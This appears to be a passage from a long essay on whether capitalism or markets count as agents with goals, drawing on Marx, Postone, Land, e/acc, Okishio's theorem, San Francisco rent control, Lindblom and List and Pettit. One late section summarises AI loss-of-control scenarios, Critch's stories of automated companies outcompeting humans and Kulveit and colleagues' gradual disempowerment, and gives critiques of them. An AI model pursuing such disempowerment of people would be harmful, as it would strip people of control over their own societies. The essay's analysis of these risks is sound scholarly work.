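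It is unclear how literally Marx meant this. In the same passage he says that value has an "occult quality" and lays golden eggs, which sounds like mockery. He ends the chapter by saying that capital appears this way in circulation, that is, to someone who looks only at purchases and sales. In later chapters he traces the growth to the workers in the mill. *Automatic subject* (Micaloni, 2024) treats the comparison between capital and a subject as an analogy, though one that recent critical writers widely accept.

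In *Time, Labor and Social Domination* (1993), the historian Moishe Postone argued that capital really does have the structure Hegel ascribed to Spirit, because it moves itself and develops in a definite direction. Unlike Hegel's Spirit, capital is blind, and it consists of relations that people create among themselves and that then constrain them. An editorial note introducing Bonefeld's *Capital as subject and the existence of labor* (1995) describes Postone's position as a reversal of that of the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács, since Postone saw capital, not the working class, as the subject of history.

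Postone's best argument concerns what he called a treadmill. Suppose the bakers in a city usually bake 20 loaves an hour. One of them buys an oven that doubles her output, charges slightly less than the usual price and earns nearly twice as much per hour. The others buy the same oven to keep up. In Marx's theory, a loaf's value depends on the labour it normally takes to bake one. Once the new oven is standard, a loaf is therefore worth half as much, and an hour of baking produces the same value as before. Anyone still baking 20 loaves an hour earns half what he used to. The bakers who bought the oven are no better off than when they started, and they will have to adopt the next improvement too. The city's productivity keeps rising, although no baker set out to raise it.

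Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, criticized this way of talking. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), he argued that all social phenomena can in principle be explained through individuals and their goals, beliefs and actions. On his view, "capital strives to expand" is acceptable shorthand if the writer can say who does what and why, but it is a mistake to deduce what firms will do from what capital supposedly needs. Elster admired other parts of Marx, especially the explanations of how people acting sensibly on their own can together produce a result that none of them intended.

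Elster can explain the story of the ovens without mentioning capital, since one baker wanted to earn more and the others wanted to avoid ruin. Postone's defenders can answer that the outcome would be the same whether the bakers were greedy, kind or bored, as long as they competed, so their relations to one another explain more than their characters do. That seems right, but it isn't enough to make those relations a subject. A traffic jam also forms regardless of who is driving, and nothing in the story shows the treadmill continuing by other means when something blocks it.

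Some Marxists also object to Postone. *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination*, a hostile review, criticizes him for treating capital as a closed system and class struggle as a minor part of its almost mechanical development. If workers can win shorter hours or higher pay, the economy's direction depends partly on who wins those fights.

### From a tendency to a purpose

Nick Land, from whom Andreessen borrowed the term "techno-capital machine", left human goals out of the loop altogether. His essay "Teleoplexy" (2014) contains the line "Acceleration is techonomic time", which *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* quotes and tries to explain. "Techonomic" combines technology and economics. Better machines bring in more profit, which pays for better machines, and each turn of the loop makes the next one faster. People first built machines to make things like clothes, but in Land's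 picture the goal becomes building better machines, and selling clothes is a way to pay for them.

Land coined "teleoplexy" for the purpose that he thinks emerges from this loop. In the same essay he conceded that it can't be told apart from what biologists call teleonomy, the apparent purposefulness that natural selection gives to living things. If so, capital has a purpose in roughly the way that an eye is for seeing. But Land also expects the loop to lead to a machine intelligence beyond human control, often called the singularity. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* grants that he has identified real and important tendencies, but criticises his view that history is heading for this end, citing the climate crisis. The loop needs a habitable planet, so it could break down long before it produced such an intelligence.

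Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of technology enthusiasts who want to speed the process up. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation". Under some conditions, matter with an energy source tends to rearrange itself to absorb and disperse more of that energy. The *Notes* infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy, and they present evolution and intelligence as special cases. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" competing for resources, and capitalism as "a form of intelligence" that directs energy towards the growth of civilisation. They conclude that followers should go along with the "will of the universe".

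Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos, one of the accounts that popularised e/acc, calling charity a waste because it doesn't sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He recommended investing in start-ups instead. Marx had written, with some irony, that a capitalist who lived entirely for his role would regard his own consumption as robbing accumulation, and Jezos offers something close to that as moral advice.

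The physics doesn't support so much. England's argument builds on a theorem that compares the probability of a change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = exp(entropy produced)

Entropy here is a measure of how widely energy has spread out, in suitable units. The formula explains why a loaf never turns back into dough: baking it released heat that won't become concentrated again. We can't use the formula to predict whether a town will build a bakery or a park, because these are two different changes rather than one change and its reverse. We also can't use it to predict how fast a change will happen. At ordinary pressures, graphite is thermodynamically more stable than diamond, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice.

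Energy use and capital accumulation also don't always rise together. A large forest fire releases more energy than a village bakery will in a century but leaves less capital behind. Britain's output has grown since 2000 while its energy use has fallen, partly because it imports more goods, which take energy to make in other countries.

Even if the universe had a real tendency, people would not be obliged to further it. In a comment under the *Notes*, a reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe and the nutrients in her body will feed other living things. Tumours and regulators both obey the laws of thermodynamics, so a legislator who bans a product is acting within those laws just as much as the entrepreneur who sells it.

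Land and the *Notes* both infer a purpose from a tendency without showing that the process is organised to bring about its result. Growth that feeds on itself, like that of algae in a pond, is positive feedback, which Rosenblueth and colleagues did not count as purpose.

When coal pits stop making money, their owners invest in something else. This looks more like the driver's detour than like anything algae can do. But the owners move their money to earn more, so the move is evidence that they pursue profit. To find out whether the economy behaves as if it were pursuing accumulation, we need to look at cases where more capital means less profit, or less for people to consume.

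### What accumulation does to the rate of profit

Marx thought that accumulation would eventually reduce the rate of profit, which is profit divided by the capital invested. His spinner makes £2,000 on £10,000, or 20%. Suppose a more mechanised mill invests £9,000 in materials and machines and only £1,000 in wages. If workers still produce £1 of profit for every £1 they receive, the mill makes £1,000, or 10%. As each owner mechanises to get ahead of the others, the general rate of profit gradually falls. Reinvested profit can't make capital grow faster than the rate of profit, so by lowering that rate, accumulation would gradually slow itself.

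No sensible owner buys a machine that lowers his own profit. He buys it because it cuts his costs at current prices, but prices fall after everyone else has bought one. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that once prices settle, the general rate of profit will be higher than before, as long as the real wage (what workers can buy with an hour's pay) stays the same. According to *The transformation from value determination to value realization*, Paul Samuelson had already argued in 1957 that technical progress, a constant real wage and a falling rate of profit can't all occur together if capitalists behave rationally.

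Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997), in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*, illustrate the theorem with an economy that has one industry making production goods and another making consumption goods. They answer the complaint that the theorem is trivial by pointing out that, although a cheaper method obviously raises profit at the old prices, it is not obvious that profit will still be higher at the new ones. An innovation in an industry that sells to neither workers nor other industries, such as yacht-building, doesn't raise the general rate of profit.

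The assumption about wages matters a lot. In a hypothetical economy that produces only grain and pays for everything in grain, the usual method takes 100 hours of work to produce 100 sacks. A new method needs more seed and horse feed but only 50 hours of work.

| For 100 sacks of grain | Old method | New method, same hourly wage | New method, wages rise with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and feed | 50 | 60 | 60 |
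| Wages | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| Profit | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 33% | 19% |

If the hourly wage stays the same, the rate of profit rises to 33%, as Okishio's theorem requires. In the last column, workers and owners divide what is left after seed and feed three to two, as before. The hourly wage rises by 60%, and the rate of profit falls to 19%. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) works out conditions under which, in a more general model, the rate of profit can fall when technology cuts costs and the division between workers and owners stays the same.

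No farmer in the last column would go back to the old method, because at the new wage its labour would cost 48 sacks instead of 30, leaving a profit of 2 sacks. Every farmer has therefore chosen the most profitable method available, but they all earn a lower rate of profit than when they started. Like the two flour mills, they aren't maximising what they earn as a group.

Nakatani and Hagiwara conclude that only a rise in real wages can make the rate of profit fall in the long run. They show that the theorem also covers new products, and report that it holds for machines that last many years. It can fail where one process yields several products, such as raising sheep for wool and meat. It can also fail if owners choose their methods based on prices that are still out of balance, or keep overestimating how long their machines will be worth using, though it is hard to see why they would make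 the same mistake forever.

Real wages have risen a great deal in the rich capitalist countries since Marx's time. An economy that accumulated as fast as it could would have paid workers only what they needed to keep working and reinvested the rest. Marx said that capital constantly tends to push the cost of labour towards zero, and someone who believes the economy has the goal of maximising accumulation can reply that workers and their unions prevented this. Even so, the claim that the economy maximises accumulation predicts its behaviour poorly.

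### When an economy has too much capital

Accumulation can also come apart from consumption. Imagine a town whose ovens last one year. Replacing an oven costs €10,000, and each additional oven adds less to the town's output than the one before. In this table, in thousands of euros a year, output is 60 times the square root of the number of ovens, and competition gives half of it to the owners of the ovens:

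| Ovens | Output | Cost of replacing the ovens | Left for people to consume | What the ovens earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 9 | 180 | 90 | **90** | 90 |
| 16 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| 36 | 360 | 360 | 0 | 180 |

People consume most with nine ovens, where the town invests exactly what its ovens earn. Economists call this level of capital the golden rule. With 16 ovens, the town invests more than the ovens earn and has to make up the difference from wages. If it left seven ovens unreplaced, it could consume an extra €70,000 this year and an extra €10,000 every year afterwards. If the town behaved as if it wanted as much capital as possible, it would keep adding ovens until it had 36 and nothing left to consume.

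*Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (2017) discusses Edmund Phelps and Tjalling Koopmans's theorem that this kind of waste comes from too much capital. Accumulating everything forever is inefficient because nobody ever consumes anything. But consuming the whole stock at once counts as efficient, because any other plan would leave less for those alive at the start. The golden rule is therefore a test for too much accumulation but not for too little.

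*Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) extends the golden rule to real economies, whose growth and profits fluctuate. It compares everything capital earns in a year, before taxes and depreciation, with everything the economy invests, including housing. If capital always earns clearly more than the economy invests, it adds to what people can consume, and the economy has not accumulated too much. If capital always earns clearly less, everyone could gain from having less of it.

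In the United States, capital income exceeded investment by more than 8% of national output in every year from 1929 to 1985. In 1985, capital earned 28.0% of output and investment was 16.5%. Investment was never much more than two-thirds of capital income, and in 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, it was less than a tenth. Capital income also exceeded investment in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan in every year from 1960 to 1984. Japan invested a far larger share of its output than the United States, 28% in 1984, but its capital earned 38%.

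Abel and colleagues showed that safe assets can earn less than the economy's growth rate even when the economy doesn't have too much capital. In simple models, such a low return is a sign of too much capital, and American Treasury bills earned only 0.3% a year after inflation from 1926 to 1986, much less than the growth rate. The paper's example is an economy whose only asset is a fruit tree with an unpredictable harvest. People might value safety so much that they would accept a return below zero on a safe loan, even though the tree feeds them every year and nobody has over-invested.

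Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, repeated the test with newer data and made two large corrections. Using data that cover more kinds of business, he counted two-thirds of self-employed people's income as wages, because income such as a self-employed doctor's is mostly pay for her work. He also excluded land rent, because investment did not create the land. Abel and colleagues had discussed land rents of about 5% of output, based on the United States. Geerolf estimates them at around 17% in Japan, where land is much scarcer.

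After these corrections, none of the advanced economies he examined passed the test for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea had invested more than their capital earned. Geerolf acknowledges that South Korea may simply have been catching up with richer countries. For most of the others the result is inconclusive, because an economy passes only if capital earns more than is invested every year, and fails only if it earns less every year. The United States would meet the condition for over-accumulation if the calculations still overstated capital's earnings by about 3% of output. The result therefore depends on how one values land and divides income such as a doctor's between labor and capital, and the wide margin found in 1989 no longer looks secure.

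Even if Geerolf is right about Japan, that wouldn't show that the Japanese economy was accumulating for its own sake. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a competitive economy can end up with too much capital simply because people save for their old age. Geerolf likewise describes an excess of savings relative to good investments, and suggests that more government borrowing, or pensions funded by current workers' contributions, might leave everyone better off. A 40-year-old woman who invests part of her salary in shares so that she can buy food at 80 adds to the country's capital, but her goal is to consume.

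Geerolf also cites company evidence that would better fit Marx's view. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that from 1951 to 2000 the average return on American shares was much higher than the income companies earned on their shareholders' capital. Taken at face value, this means companies earned less on the money they reinvested than it cost their shareholders. But Fama and French also used the growth of dividends and earnings to estimate the return shareholders had expected, and by that measure the average investment was profitable.

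### Payouts and data centres

Companies also return a great deal of money to their shareholders, which a manager whose only aim was to enlarge her company's capital would not do. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024 and spent more than $940 billion buying back their own shares.

Money that leaves one company may be reinvested in another. If a tobacco company buys back €1 million of shares and the sellers invest the money in a new robot maker, accumulation has only moved from one company to the other. Abel and colleagues accounted for this by counting buybacks as dividends and new share issues as negative dividends, so that the two cancel out. The remainder, more than 8% of American output every year, was money that the business sector as a whole had not reinvested. Some of it went to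 taxes, and much of the rest was available for households to spend.

The technology companies seem to be a better case for Marx. In 2025 and 2026 the largest American ones spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres to run AI systems. Two of them, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, had paid their first dividends only in 2024. In July of that year Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. His reasoning is close to Marx's claim that competition forces owners to enlarge their capital in order to keep it.

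An executive who expected AI to be very profitable would have spent the money too. If the returns disappoint, the companies' response will help distinguish the two explanations. If they stop building and go back to buying their own shares, they were after profit. If they all keep building at a loss because none dares to stop first, Marx's account of competition fits better, although each would still be trying to save its own business.

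Heavy investment also occurs outside capitalism. Marx observed that production on a growing scale occurs in "economic forms of society of the most different kinds". Soviet planners chose to invest a very large share of the country's output for decades, although there were no private owners to compete with one another.

The evidence suggests that owners reinvest when they expect it to be profitable, and that competition stops them from neglecting it for long. An observer can therefore predict that capital will usually grow in a capitalist economy. But this doesn't mean that such an economy behaves as if it were maximising accumulation, since over more than fifty years American investment never took much more than two-thirds of what capital earned. Japan may have accumulated capital past the point where more of it helps anyone, but the likeliest reason is that its people were saving for retirement.

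## Whether the system resists being redirected

If capitalism has a goal, it should find another way to reach it when a government blocks one, as a driver takes a side street when the main road is closed. Many people believe that it does. In February 2026 a user of an internet forum asked whether Adam Smith's invisible hand is an agent, and pointed out that price caps seldom get rid of prices. Buyers queue for hours, offer bribes or favours, or get worse goods for the same money. Banned trade moves to middlemen and informal markets, and when a currency collapses, people go on trading in foreign money or in goods.

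The post proposes four questions for deciding whether something like a market is an agent. Does it persist and adapt as its surroundings change? Do past events shape its later behaviour in ways no single participant accounts for? Do different interventions lead to different, organised responses, or does everything get worse? Does the pattern recover after a disruption? The post doesn't claim to answer these questions for markets.

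The four tests pick out organised patterns, but some organised patterns have no goal. A river passes all four. It lasts for thousands of years, shifts its course after a landslide, and follows the bed that earlier floods carved. A dam turns part of it into a lake, whereas a canal draws some of its water away. After a drought, it flows again. But a driver may head away from home for a mile to reach the motorway, while a river can't climb a low ridge to reach a deeper valley beyond, because water only runs downhill.

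A market's resistance to a policy could have several sources. People whose income is at risk may look for ways around the policy to serve their own goals, and most of them will stop if somebody makes up their loss. Resistance could also be like that of a spring, which pushes back harder the further it is compressed but has no other response if it is clamped shut. Finally, the economy itself could be pursuing an outcome, in which case new routes to that outcome should keep opening in ways that the goals of the people involved don't explain.

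### Paying for bread under a price cap

Suppose the bakers in a town sell 100 loaves a day at €2, and the council caps the price at €1. At that price they bake only 60 loaves, although customers want 150. Suppose each of the 60 keenest customers would pay at least €2.80. People will then arrive earlier, until the last customer to get a loaf has spent time in the queue that she values at €1.80. She gives up €2.80 in money and time for the loaf, compared with €2 before the cap.

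The bakers gain nothing from the queue, so they keep baking 60 loaves. If customers bribe them instead, and nobody punishes it, baking more becomes profitable again. The bakers bake more, the bribes shrink, and the town returns to its old outcome of 100 loaves at €2 each, with half of that price paid under the counter. Someone who says that the price always comes back is combining this case with the queue, where the market ends up somewhere worse.

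Some price caps meet no such resistance. The island's single flour mill produced 45 sacks a day and charged €55. If the government caps the price at €40, the mill can no longer gain by holding back flour, so it profits most by producing 60 sacks, the number customers want at that price. The miller earns less and will probably object, but the cap causes no shortage.

### Rent control in San Francisco

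San Francisco's rent control shows how businesses can get around a regulation. In 1979 the city limited rent increases but exempted new buildings and owner-occupied buildings with four apartments or fewer. Larger businesses bought many of the small buildings and sold a small share of each to someone who lived there, which kept the exemption. In November 1994 voters narrowly ended the small-building exemption for buildings from 1979 or earlier, but newer ones stayed exempt.

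Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) used this arbitrary difference in dates as a natural experiment in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*. They compared small buildings built from 1900 to 1979 with small buildings built in the 1980s in the same neighbourhoods, tracking people's addresses and each property's history for years afterwards.

The law helped many existing tenants stay in their homes, as its supporters wanted. Five to ten years later, about 18% of tenants in the uncontrolled buildings still lived at the same address. In the controlled buildings the share was 3.5 percentage points higher, and most of the tenants who stayed because of the law would otherwise have left the city.

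Landlords responded by taking apartments off the rental market. Controlled buildings became 8 percentage points more likely to turn into condominiums or similar housing that people buy. In the long run the number of renters in them fell by about 15%, and the number of renters still under rent control by about 25%, because some landlords had replaced old buildings with new, exempt ones. The method depended on the neighbourhood:

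| Effect of rent control | Where house prices rose most | Where house prices rose least |
|---|---|---|
| Renters living in the buildings | −21% | −11% |
| Owners living in the buildings | +12% | +6% |
| Conversion to condominiums | +10% | +5.8% |
| Demolition and rebuilding | +3.2% | +9.3% |

Diamond and colleagues suggest that landlords rebuilt less in expensive areas because planning rules there made new construction very difficult. To empty an apartment, a landlord could move in himself, evict the tenants to take the building off the rental market, or pay them to leave. In the areas where prices rose fastest, older tenants who had moved in recently were less likely to stay than similar tenants without rent control.

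This is the same kind of plasticity that the driver shows. But a landlord who spends money on architects now in order to sell apartments later is pursuing his own income, and that explains both the conversions and where they happened. The figures can be explained without assuming that the housing market itself had a goal.

The market also didn't return to its earlier state. Most of the renters in these buildings remained under rent control, and those who stayed in their apartments kept their cheaper rents. People looking for a home paid for part of that benefit. In an earlier version of the article, Diamond and colleagues estimated that the loss of rental housing raised rents across the city by 5.1%, but the published version says only that it probably raised them. That increase resembles the push of a spring, since fewer apartments for the same number of people means higher rents, whatever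 anyone intends.

### How investors can restrain a government

An economic slump can push a government to drop a policy even if no business leader lobbies against it. Suppose a government raises taxes on company profits. Owners now expect to earn less from a new factory, so they postpone it or build it abroad. Fewer people find work, tax revenue falls, and voters blame the government, which then drops the policy or loses the next election.

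The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this mechanism in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Governments can order people to pay taxes, but they have to induce them to invest or hire, as Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. Many reforms weaken that inducement. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, the automatic punishment would be unemployment. Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, although every democracy so far has had a market economy.

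Reforms don't always bring the punishment. In a 2019 article, Doruk Cengiz and three colleagues studied 138 increases in state minimum wages in the United States. Pay rose, while the number of low-wage jobs stayed about the same over the following five years. None of these increases was close to an overnight doubling, so Lindblom's example could still be right. But if markets react little to moderate reforms, they restrict governments less than the word "prison" suggests.

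The dependence is mutual. The New York Review of Books attributes to Lindblom the rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. An owner who moves her money abroad needs courts and police there as well.

It is often hard to tell an automatic reaction from a deliberate threat. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who warned before an election of the risk of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". His warning could be a forecast, a threat or both. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* distinguishes structural power, which comes from investment decisions that the market coordinates, from instrumental power, the ability to organise and lobby. The article uses both kinds of power together to explain why business in Latin America has sometimes failed to stop tax increases.

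Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) argue in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* that companies sometimes deliberately withhold investment until a government changes its policy. Even when a slump begins for other reasons, as in 2008, companies can offer to invest again in exchange for concessions. In such cases, the people resisting know what they want, just as striking train drivers do.

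In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) tested the automatic version in a mathematical model. They concluded that almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment, if the government uses the right taxes and transfers. Such taxes apply to the profit that owners spend on themselves but not to the profit they reinvest.

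Suppose a baker can buy an oven for €100,000 that will bring in €110,000 a year later and then fall apart. Her return is 10%. The government taxes profit at 50% but lets her deduct the whole cost of the oven at once, which saves her €50,000 of tax on her other profit. A year later it takes half of the €110,000. She has put in €50,000 and received €55,000, so her return is still 10%.

| When the tax applies | What she pays for the oven | What she keeps a year later | Return |
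|---|---|---|---|
| Never | €100,000 | €110,000 | 10% |
| In both years | €50,000 | €55,000 | 10% |
| Only in the second year | €100,000 | €55,000 | −45% |

The last row shows what happens if the government announces the tax a year in advance. A baker who buys the oven now gets no deduction but still pays the tax later, so she will wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein also found that policies which don't reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while people expect them. A government that faces an election during that year may abandon a tax that would have done no lasting harm.

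The arithmetic assumes the baker stays where she is. A company with an unusually profitable idea that would work anywhere still has a reason to choose a country with lower taxes. Even so, the model shows that the mechanism blocks particular taxes at particular times and doesn't protect owners' incomes in general.

In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank examined 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with cuts in companies' tax burdens, especially during economic crises. Lindblom's account, in which weak investment puts pressure on governments, predicts this pattern, but ministers who simply believed that tax cuts revive a weak economy would produce it too.

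### France, Britain and the American car

France came close to Lindblom's description after the Socialist François Mitterrand became president in May 1981. His government raised the minimum wage and welfare benefits, hired more public employees, and nationalised large banks and industrial groups. Meanwhile, other countries were holding demand down. French households spent part of their extra income on imports, the trade deficit grew, and investors moved money out of the country. By March 1983 the government had devalued the franc three times. It then chose to cut spending and keep the franc in the European Monetary System, which limited how far member currencies could move against each other.

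Wealthy investors were only partly responsible for this retreat. Families that spent their larger allowances on German washing machines also put pressure on the franc. The government could have let the currency fall further, as some of Mitterrand's advisers wanted. Several reforms that favoured workers survived, including a fifth week of paid holiday and retirement at 60. The nationalised companies stayed in public hands until voters elected a right-wing parliament in 1986.

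In Britain, investors turned against a government that was trying to help companies and high earners. On 23 September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, mostly financed by borrowing. He planned to abolish the top rate of income tax and cancel an increase in corporation tax. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and investors demanded much higher interest on government bonds.

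Falling bond prices then forced pension funds to raise cash by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England began buying them. Within a month, a new Chancellor reversed nearly all the tax cuts and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation. Company tax rose from 19% to 25% the following April.

The sell-off is hard to explain if the economy had the goal of maximising what owners keep after tax, since it hurt many shareholders. The people who sold were simply trying to avoid losing money on loans to a government whose finances they no longer trusted. Mitterrand and Truss had opposite ideas about who should get the money, but both ran into trouble with investors who were free to sell a currency or a bond.

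The American government redirected an industry far more thoroughly in February 1942, when it stopped the production of civilian cars. Carmakers had built more than 3 million cars the year before and had been reluctant to cut production while customers were buying. They were soon making tanks, aircraft engines and military lorries, and they produced almost no cars for private buyers until 1945. Buyers of meat and petrol found black markets, but no hidden industry replaced the missing cars, because a car factory is hard to conceal and the government controlled the steel and rubber.

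The owners' losses were small, because the government paid for many of the new factories and signed contracts that covered the companies' costs plus a fee. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary in 1940 that a capitalist country preparing for war has to let business make money out of it, or business won't work. Once the companies could earn money from tanks, most of their resistance disappeared, as one would expect if the resistance had come from people protecting their income.

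Someone who thinks the system has a larger goal can reply that in 1942 the government diverted production but left profit alone, so the system had nothing to resist. That is a fair reading, but it makes the claim much narrower. If the economy can stop making one of its main products within weeks as long as companies get paid, then the goal that persists is each company's pursuit of profit.

### Explaining an institution by its effects

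Some Marxists hold that capitalism also resists change in slower ways, through laws and institutions that survive because they are useful to it. This is a functional explanation, meaning that it explains why something exists or persists by its effects. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended such explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that a society has the form of ownership it does because that form helps its productive powers develop, and that it has the laws and government it does because they keep that form stable.

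Cohen explains a change by a fact that already holds before the change happens, so he does not put the effect before its cause. For example, larger factories in a shoe industry might make shoes more cheaply. If the factories then grow, the explanation is that growth would cut costs, which was true before they grew.

Jon Elster objected that explaining an institution by its benefit to capital is worthless without a mechanism leading from the benefit back to the institution. If state schools appear wherever factories would profit from workers who can read, factory owners may have demanded the schools. But schools and factories may also both appear in rich towns, where parents can afford to pay for teachers. In that case the schools would still benefit the factories, but the benefit would not explain why the schools exist.

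Elster also complained that a determined writer can find a benefit to capital in anything. Such a writer can say that harsh policing protects property or that gentle policing makes the system look fair. As with Dennett's lectern, the writer chooses the goal to fit what has already happened.

Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism behind it. Naturalists before Darwin had reason to think animals have certain features because those features are useful, although they didn't know about natural selection. If large factories repeatedly appear where they would save money, and not where they wouldn't, we may conclude that the savings explain them. We can find out later whether managers planned the growth or competition removed the small factories. He agreed that some mechanism must exist, and that an explanation without one is incomplete.

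Cohen seems right about shoe factories, because there are thousands of them to compare. There are fewer capitalist countries, and they copy each other's laws, so a few examples of a helpful institution prove much less. Knowing the mechanism also helps us predict exceptions. In "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977), the sociologist Fred Block argued that officials protect business because their budgets and popularity depend on investment, which depends on business confidence. If so, officials should need that confidence less in wartime, when government orders keep factories busy, and they did need it less in 1942.

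Block's account supplies the mechanism Elster asked for, but that mechanism works through officials who want to stay in office and investors who want a return. Their aims can explain why governments so often favour business, so we don't need to attribute a goal to the economy as well.

### Resistance without an agent

A process might be hard to redirect even if nobody in it is defending the outcome. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch (2021) calls some processes like this robust agent-agnostic processes. "Robust" means the process recovers from interference, and "agent-agnostic" means it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it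 easier to change the whole group's plan.

Critch, an AI researcher, focuses mainly on competition. He tells several versions of a story in which companies hand their decisions over to software. In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, some banks automate to avoid falling behind, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. In every version, companies that hesitate lose ground, governments fail to regain control, and a network of automated companies ends up using the land, water and air that people need to live.

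Critch sees competitive pressure as a control loop, because it removes slower ways of producing and keeps faster ones, whichever company introduces them. He advises against treating such processes as agents, which he thinks would confuse people more than it would help them. He wants people to look for control loops beyond the usual examples of companies and governments. He thinks making each AI system safe would be valuable, but might not be enough unless someone also reduced the competitive pressure.

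The restaurant comparison is weak in one respect. The walkers' shared goal of eating there explains why the group is robust, but no company in the stories wants humanity to lose control. The stories are also invented, so their common ending isn't evidence that real events would end that way.

Critics have asked how automated companies would cause harm if each one still serves its shareholders. Such a company could compete as hard as any other and then spend its profits on things people want, including clean water. Critch can answer that a company that held back to protect the water would lose to one that didn't. This problem is common with harms that have no price, and governments have sometimes solved it with a tax or a ban. Another reader asked for a study of one real process of this kind, including its cause and the evidence that it exists. San Francisco's landlords might be an example,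 since it mattered little which of them converted a building, but they only partly undid the law. The pauses in training at AI companies in 2026 also suggest that competitors can slow down, at least for a few weeks.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loss of control that requires neither hostile AI nor a sudden leap in AI abilities. Economies and governments now depend on people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, so a government that neglects its citizens risks losing that support. If machines did most of the work and companies that use them paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Citizens would then find it harder to get laws protecting their remaining influence, and might lose more of it.

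This is Lindblom's mechanism with a change in who has the leverage. Workers can also withhold labor that a government needs, as they do in a general strike. Automation would weaken that threat but leave intact investors' threat to withhold investment.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because new data centres need customers, willing lenders and functioning power grids, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might not supply them. People may also react while they still have votes and own shares.

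If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the process by which people lose power would resist correction because each step weakens the people who could reverse the next one. This is positive feedback, as in a landslide, where falling rocks knock others loose. A landslide becomes very hard to stop, but it doesn't adapt to get around a wall that holds the first rocks. A system that had the goal of removing people from power would try something else after every law that blocked it, so new laws would always be needed. If the process is only positive feedback, acting early matters most.

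## Whether a market counts as one agent

The goals of landlords, investors and ministers explain most of the ways an economy resists a policy. The economy may still have goals of its own, just as a driver has the goal of getting home even though her nerve cells explain everything she does. We therefore need a way to tell when many parts make up one agent. Philosophers have worked on this question for companies, courts and committees, and computer scientists have recently turned it into a formal test.

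### What a group needs

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential answer in *Group Agency* (2011). List built on it to define an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). A bakery company can meet these conditions with a sales forecast, a profit target, and managers who close shops when the forecast falls short of the target.

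The definition doesn't mention feelings, so Searle would say that it captures only as-if intentionality. The definition doesn't require a mysterious group mind either. List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The company's forecast, for example, exists only because people write it, read it and act on it.

A crowd leaving a stadium is not an agent by this test, although each person in it is. A market is harder to classify because its prices can work like beliefs, as in the betting market. But if a market is an agent, its aims have to come from something other than its prices.

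### Three directors and a second shop

An agent also has to keep its views roughly consistent, or it can't act on them. Suppose the three directors of a bakery company are deciding whether to open a second shop. They agree that the shop should open only if there are enough customers nearby and the company can afford the rent.

| | Enough customers? | Affordable rent? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
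| Ella | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frank | Yes | No | No |
| Greta | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority isn't. It accepts both conditions for opening the shop and then votes against opening it.

Pettit discusses a similar legal case in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). A defendant should get a retrial if his first trial used inadmissible evidence or if he was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, yet two of the three judges favour a retrial.

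The bakery's board can repair the inconsistency in several ways. It can vote only on the two conditions and accept what follows, in which case the shop opens. It can vote only on the shop, which stays closed, and record that the conditions weren't met. Or the chair can notice the problem and ask the directors to discuss it again. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, List and Pettit hold that real groups in this position act as an agent would and keep the group rational.

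As a result, a company can do something that none of its directors favours. If there were a third condition, that the company has enough trained bakers, and each director doubted a different condition, all three would vote against the shop. But if the board voted on each condition separately, each would pass by two votes to one and the shop would open.

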